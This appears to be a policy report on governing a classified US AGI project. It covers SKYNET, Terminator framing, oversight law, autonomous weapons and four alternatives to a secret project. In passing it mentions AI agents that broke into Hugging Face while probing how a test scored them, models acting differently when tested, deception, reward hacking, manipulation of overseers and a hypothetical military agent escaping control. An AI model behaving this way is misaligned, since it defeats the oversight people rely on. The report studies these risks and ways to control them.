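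Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted much of the story but doubted its first ending, which depends on people staying nearly as defenceless as they are now. He argued that if AI were curing diseases and running the economy, people would also have much better defences against viruses and hackers. The forecasters can reply that people would have built those defences with help from the AI they were defending against.

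### The NSA programme called SKYNET

The NSA had a real programme called SKYNET, which searched phone records for people who travelled and made calls as terrorist couriers do. It didn't control any weapons. The public learned of it in 2015 from documents Edward Snowden leaked. One document showed that the programme had picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who met militants to interview them. NDTV reports that the programme no longer runs in its original form.

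The leaked slides describe records from about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. In one test, the method missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people. Applied to everyone, that would be about 99,000 innocent people, far more than the number of couriers there could have been. The documents don't show that SKYNET chose targets for drone strikes, though some writers have concluded that it did. Analysts may have treated its results only as leads. Either way, the danger came from people trusting a weak statistical method in secret, not from the method itself, which could not resist or deceive anybody.

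Snowden also told *Wired* in 2014 about a programme called MonsterMind, which he said would block cyberattacks automatically and could strike back without a person's approval. That would resemble the fictional Skynet more than SKYNET did, but no published document confirms his account. Britain has also called its military communications satellites Skynet since 1969, fifteen years before the first *Terminator* film.

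### Does the comparison help?

Films have sometimes led to good policy. President Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked his most senior general whether someone could really break into the military's computers. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers. The film got many details wrong, but it prompted him to ask an answerable question.

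The Terminator films have given officials a quick way to raise a difficult subject. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American officer, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" to describe machines that could decide to kill, and do it, before people had agreed on the rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, some people started calling 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day", according to WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The nickname probably brought the story to people who would never have read a technical report about it.

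The Skynet comparison also encourages people to worry about the wrong things. WTOP News mentions a Reddit user who said Skynet had arrived in response to Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely people are to be militants. Lavender raises serious questions about how much officers rely on its scores and how many civilians die as a result, but these questions aren't about a machine escaping human control. Calling Lavender Skynet takes attention away from the people who decided to use it.

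NDTV's article on Skynet has a similar problem. It reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes AI agents have human-like consciousness for all practical purposes. But Bostrom says only, in the words it quotes, that models can often tell when they are being tested and may act differently, which is worrying for different reasons.

Research on public opinion is limited and only suggestive. In a British survey published in 2019 by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 42% of people could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. Young and Carpenter found in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove that the films changed anyone's mind, because people who already disliked such weapons might prefer those films.

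Politicians can also use the comparison to dismiss the whole subject. An official can correctly say that the Terminator isn't real, and listeners may think he has answered the concern. Someone looking for Skynet would check whether AI controlled the missiles and whether it seemed hostile. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were trying to find out how a test would score them, would have passed both checks.

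The films may also affect how AI behaves, because language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines turning on people. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly gave more misaligned answers in later tests. Extra documents about AI behaving well cut the rate of such answers from 45% to 9%.

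## What safeguards could a classified project have, and what are the alternatives?

A government could give a classified AGI project emergency stop procedures, internal inspectors and a board that can block the next step. US law also gives some outsiders a right to examine secret programmes. Nearly all of these safeguards depend on people who understand AI and feel free to contradict the project's leaders, and secrecy makes such people scarcer. Governments could instead leave the work to companies under public rules, run it openly, share it with other countries or agree to stop.

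### A project that might have to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance about how a centralised project could reduce its risks. She says it should have four priorities but describes only three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, for instance by checking whether its fixes for deception and reward hacking still work as models grow. It should remain able to leave the race. It should also plan from the start for what happens if it succeeds, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She thinks this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

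She would also forbid the project from taking a risky step without a safety case, and she thinks nobody can yet write a full one for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to stop at some point, and nobody knows for how long. She accepts this, but a government that had launched the project to beat China might not, and would be tempted to loosen the rules instead.

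### Seven safety features

Engineers who work with a model will usually notice a new danger before their leaders do, and the plan's reporting rules are meant to keep those leaders informed. Teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew by a set factor. The choice of factor greatly affects how often reports would be due. In 2025 OpenAI's policy was to test after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If effective compute grew 64-fold, those policies would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

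For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour. For less urgent disagreements, she prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A surrogate can argue the case to keep the complainant anonymous. Both systems could work in secret, although in a team of thirty, colleagues might easily guess who had complained.

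The pause rules address cases where a junior employee sees a danger but lacks the rank to stop the work. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, just as anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. The longer the pause, the more senior the person who would have to approve it. The president could also order a halt. Every order would go through one designated person, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The project would need deputies, because that person might be ill or reluctant to annoy the director. A spy could also halt training as sabotage, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. None of these rules requires openness, and because the government would control the pauses, they wouldn't conflict with NSPM-11's rule against disabling by outsiders.

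The technical teams would also have to present a safety case at four checkpoints: before training, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. Nuclear regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The plan leaves the equivalent number for AI to the project's board. Even if the board accepted only a 0.1% chance of disaster at each checkpoint, the total risk over ten successive models would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%.

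The board's purpose is to prevent the project's leaders from being the only judges of their own work. Its members would be civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it legal power to block a training run or the internal use of a model. The nearest precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party. But the Department of Energy can reject its recommendations. Secrecy would weaken an AI board because its members couldn't discuss their doubts with colleagues who lack clearances. A president who wanted the project to move faster might also replace them. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members, before his term ended.

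People can ignore written rules, so an internal audit team would check compliance and try to break the project's safety methods. Another team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in whether to proceed, which should make it less likely to bias its estimates. However, nobody has a reliable method for making such estimates. Both teams would also work for the project they were judging, and under secrecy their independence would depend largely on the project's leaders.

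A separate intelligence division would guard against racing a rival that isn't racing. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it kept apart from the builders, who have a motive to exaggerate China's progress. The division would also write plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of the weights, and a coup by people inside the project. Intelligence work suits secrecy, but the senior staff who know the coup plan might be the plotters. The pause plan involves telling China about the pause and ideally showing it evidence of what went wrong, so a secret project would have to decide in advance what it could reveal.

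The verification programme, probably based at one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would develop ways to monitor an agreement for a time when both countries want to stop but can't check each other. It is the least suited to secrecy of the seven features, because China won't trust a monitoring device it can't examine. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore put the work outside the core project, with looser clearances and foreign partners.

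The last feature is a plan for using AI to do the project's research, with limits on the AI's authority and on how much it may speed up the work. Suppose 20 people can review all the research at today's pace. If AI made the work 30 times faster, the project would need 600 reviewers, or the original 20 would see only about 3% of it. A speed limit could work in a secret project, but speed is what a government in a race most wants.

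### What oversight does US law already provide?

Which members of Congress learn about a secret project depends on its legal form. The defence committees receive reports on the Pentagon's special access programmes, but fewer members are told about programmes for which the normal reporting requirements are waived. Intelligence agencies must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of covert action abroad to eight congressional leaders.

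Telling only a few congressional leaders about a secret programme can be nearly useless when the subject is technical. In July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's secret surveillance programmes, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, because he couldn't consult his staff, felt unable to evaluate the programmes fully, let alone endorse them. The surveillance continued. A senator who was told that a model had passed its alignment tests would be in much the same position. Congress could appoint cleared specialists to help, but it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the rules for the most secret programmes can keep out staff of any kind.

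Members of Congress could also question the AI companies that work for the project. Trump made that harder on 20 November 2026 with an order on federal contractors, according to a summary published alongside Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Contractors must immediately tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and must follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. The order may be tested soon, since Democrats are about to take control of both chambers and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, as The Legal 500 reports.

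Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and can demand documents. They may report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety", which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks could cover a catastrophic AI risk. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must be told. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Even an independent inspector would need staff who could tell a safe model from one that was good at passing tests, and Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that inspectors general have such staff. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one who monitored the rebuilding of Afghanistan.

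The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a secret AGI project would draw on the same limited supply of expertise.

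Employees of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to Congress. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an official who wanted to bury an engineer's warning might say that the engineer only disagreed about acceptable risk. Officials can also miss the deadlines, and an AI agent can do a great deal in a few weeks. In 2019 the acting intelligence chief at first withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and it reached the congressional intelligence committees about six weeks after the whistleblower had filed it.

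Many of the project's researchers would be contractors. A 2013 law protects contractors who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but it excludes those working for intelligence agencies, who are covered by another statute. The wording also fits AI badly, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is deceiving its makers can't say what it will do or when. Hastings-Woodhouse supports protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help if the person who hears the warning can act on it.

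### The rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said it prohibited no particular weapon system.

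The directive is a poor safeguard against the kind of system that misbehaved in 2026, because it doesn't apply to cyber tools. An agent that breaks into a foreign network can therefore escape a review that an autonomous gun would need. The directive's boundaries are uncertain even for physical weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system, along with the drone that carries the explosive.

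NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and then to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. No new version seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or simply not published the update.

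The Pentagon has withheld related policy before. In April 2026 it approved new guidance on choosing targets, which is unclassified but not public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the guidance foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and warns that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions.

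The Pentagon is setting up a command to use such weapons on a large scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo under which the Pentagon would nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command would begin operating by 1 October. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

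Congress may turn some of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the unfinished defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The military would also have to keep records of how targets were selected, and a central register would record failures and near misses. These rules would be useful, but the office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

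### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The joint statement was valuable coming from two rivals, but it wasn't a treaty, it didn't include Russia, and it gave neither country a way to check that the other was complying.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a country could keep the Lima promise and still rely on an AI system to report an incoming attack.

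The Senate committee's draft would write a similar limit into American law by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, whereas a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Neither the pledges nor the draft would stop a secret project from building a system that could break into a nuclear network without permission.

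### Four alternatives to a classified project

The alternatives differ in how well they keep out spies, how much outsiders can see, how much pressure they create to hurry, and who ends up with power. The entries below are rough judgements, and each depends on details that governments would have to negotiate.

| Alternative | Security | Outside scrutiny | Pressure to race | Concentration of power |
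|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies with public reporting | Weak against the best spies | Good, if the rules cover internal models | High, between companies and between countries | Several companies share it |
| Open national programme | Guarded weights, published research | Good | Still high between countries | One government, with Congress watching |
| Joint international project | As good as its least careful member | Members watch one another | Low if the main rivals join | One institution, several governments |
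| Agreed halt | Little new to steal | Needs intrusive inspections | Low while it lasts | Today's leaders keep their lead |

**Private companies** are already building frontier models, so this route needs the fewest changes. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reporting duties Kokotajlo proposes would go much further. Employees can change jobs, rival laboratories can find one another's mistakes, and courts can hear complaints in public.

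But a company can report a danger accurately and still carry on, because it expects a competitor to carry on too. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The rules may also not cover classified work. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. And a company that objects to what an agency is doing may lose its contracts, since NSPM-11 directs agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies.

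**An open national programme** would resemble the Apollo Moon programme. Chessen and Martell calculate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of American economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion a year now. Their version would fund much more than one giant model, including safety research, new power stations, shared data and approaches to AI that companies neglect. It would also help small businesses adopt AI, as agricultural advisers once helped farmers adopt new methods. The programme would still protect valuable models from theft.

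They also doubt that the United States would win a race to build power stations and data centres, because China builds both very quickly. They fear that a secret military project would turn the public against AI. They write that nuclear power caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but lost public trust partly because of its association with nuclear weapons.

China could read whatever such a programme published, so the programme might speed up the rival it was meant to stay ahead of. Openness would not necessarily slow anyone down either, since Apollo was also a race. Apollo's history is more encouraging about pausing for safety. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. Congress held hearings, engineers redesigned much of the spacecraft, and no American crew flew for about 20 months. The United States still reached the Moon first, though it helped that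 the Soviets also stopped flying crews after a cosmonaut died in a crash that April. Chessen and Martell concede that a large public programme may seem unrealistic while the administration is shrinking the federal government.

**A joint international project** would remove much of the reason to race if the United States and China both took part. If only America's allies joined, China might see it as little different from an American project. Members would have a motive to watch each other, which could provide expert scrutiny even if the public saw little. But every member's spies would have a legitimate way to get access, and one institution would hold an enormously powerful system.

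Getting rivals to join is the hardest part of an international AI project. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. It offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Rivals in an AI project would also have to agree on who hands over their best models and chips first. Rivals do sometimes build things together. The United States, China and Russia are all members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the machine on about ten years later, but in 2024 the project delayed the start of research to 2034. Such slow progress might make an AI project safer, provided nobody outside it was moving faster.

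**An agreed halt** is the only one of the four that would stop governments and companies from building more dangerous systems while researchers worked on control. It would have to cover classified sites as well as commercial ones, and inspectors would have little to measure. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by how enriched the uranium is, but a forbidden training run leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a permitted one.

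Controls built into AI chips might solve part of this problem. One design would make a chip stop working without a valid licence. Another would prevent chips from joining into large clusters, and a more flexible device would block forbidden computations. Advocates of the flexible device think they could build a convincing prototype in about 18 months, though RAND researchers expect chip-based controls to take several years to develop and deploy. The roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist wouldn't have these controls, so inspectors would still have to find and count those chips.

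Rivals have a good precedent for working on verification methods together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of verifying a treaty their leaders had signed in 1974. But the treaty didn't come into force until 1990, and AI could change beyond recognition in 16 years.

Even with good inspections, a successful cheat would gain more under a halt than under any other arrangement, because it would keep working on AI while everyone else had stopped. The threat of sabotage might discourage cheating, but it would risk starting a war.

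### The agreements of September 2026

Governments and companies took small steps towards two of these alternatives in September 2026. On the 29th, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. In early December, the companies' main deadlines under the accord had not yet passed.

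The accord covers how companies run themselves. An auditor might examine how a company trains a model that it later sells to the Pentagon, which would have some value. But the reported terms put no duty on an agency that retrains the model on secret data, and an auditor without a clearance couldn't examine the model on a classified network.

Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The Chinese statement called it simply an AI dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Their September announcements provided for talks but did not limit either country's AI systems, classified or otherwise, or grant any right to inspect them.

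The incident channel could still be useful for secret programmes. If an American military AI agent escaped human control and started attacking Chinese computers, Beijing would have good reason to think Washington had ordered the attack. An American official could use the channel to say it was an accident, but that would mean admitting the agent existed, and Beijing might not believe the explanation.
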